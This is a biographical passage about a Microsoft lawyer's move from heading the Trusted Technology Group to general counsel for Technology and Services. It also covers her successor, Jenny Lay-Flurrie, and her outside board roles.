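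A day later, Gorman (2026) reported in the Law360 article *Microsoft Legal Shifts After GC Leaves To Join Meta* that a "longtime Microsoft Corp. lawyer and executive" was taking over Mahoney's group. Microsoft described the change as an integration that would support innovation.

That person was probably Hutson, though this is an inference. She fits the description because she is a lawyer, had been at the company since 2008 and had held executive posts outside legal work. Her new duties also match Mahoney's. When he became general counsel in 2025, he wrote that his team supported "engineering, sales and marketing", according to Governance Intelligence's *Cross-party politics* (2025). NAWL's biography of Hutson lists the same three functions and adds regulatory and compliance work. The addition would make sense if the "integration" joined Mahoney's lawyers with others who worked on regulation,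 which her previous group had covered.

The timing also fits, since Hutson still had her Trusted Technology title in the December 2025 human rights report and had a successor there by February 2026. But Microsoft has many long-serving lawyers, so the match in duties is stronger evidence than the description.

The new post returned her to legal work. As head of HR Legal she had advised Microsoft as an employer, but as general counsel for the Technology and Services Group she advises on what the company builds, how it sells and markets its products, and how it complies with the law. According to the NAWL biography, her group also helps the company "navigate complex geopolitical challenges", which could include disputes like the one over Israel, though the biography gives no examples.

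Jonathan Palmer, the chief legal officer, ranks above her. According to Global Legal Post's *Microsoft promotes GC to CLO role as legal chief steps down*, his responsibilities include litigation, competition law, intellectual property, employment and immigration. Hutson's former specialties are therefore in his part of the department, not hers. Descriptions of both jobs include compliance, and it is unclear how they divide it.

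The undated NAWL biography gives Technology for Fundamental Rights as her previous post and leaves out the Trusted Technology Group, so it omits her time in charge of responsible AI. There is no sign that she has changed jobs since becoming general counsel.

### Her successor

Jenny Lay-Flurrie took over the Trusted Technology Group in February 2026. She had joined Microsoft in 2005 and been its chief accessibility officer for a decade, according to GeekWire. Accessibility had been part of Hutson's work since 2021, so Lay-Flurrie probably came from within Hutson's organization. Neil Barnett later became chief accessibility officer. He had built up the company's support service for disabled customers and its program for hiring neurodivergent people.

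Lay-Flurrie, who had been a vice president as accessibility chief, did not have Hutson's rank at first. *Tech Moves* (Stiffler, 2026) reported her promotion to corporate vice president of Trusted Technology on September 3, about seven months after she took over. By then GeekWire also listed "enterprise resilience" among the group's subjects. The progress report that Microsoft promised after the Israeli case will come under Lay-Flurrie.

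### Board seats

Outside Microsoft, Hutson chairs the board of the Seattle Metro Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for businesses in the region. She was already chair in late December 2025, when the Chamber quoted her welcoming Joe Nguyen as its chief executive and praising his understanding of how policy affects business growth and jobs. Two undated pages on the Chamber's website show her change of job at Microsoft. *Our People* gives her earlier Trusted Technology title, while another page gives her current one, general counsel for Technology and Services. That page is the only other source besides the NAWL biography that confirms her current title.

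NAWL also lists her as a board member of Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights and sustainability. Her board work relates to the subject of her last report at the Trusted Technology Group. Within Microsoft, she is executive sponsor of a network for women in CELA, where she supports mentoring and promotion.
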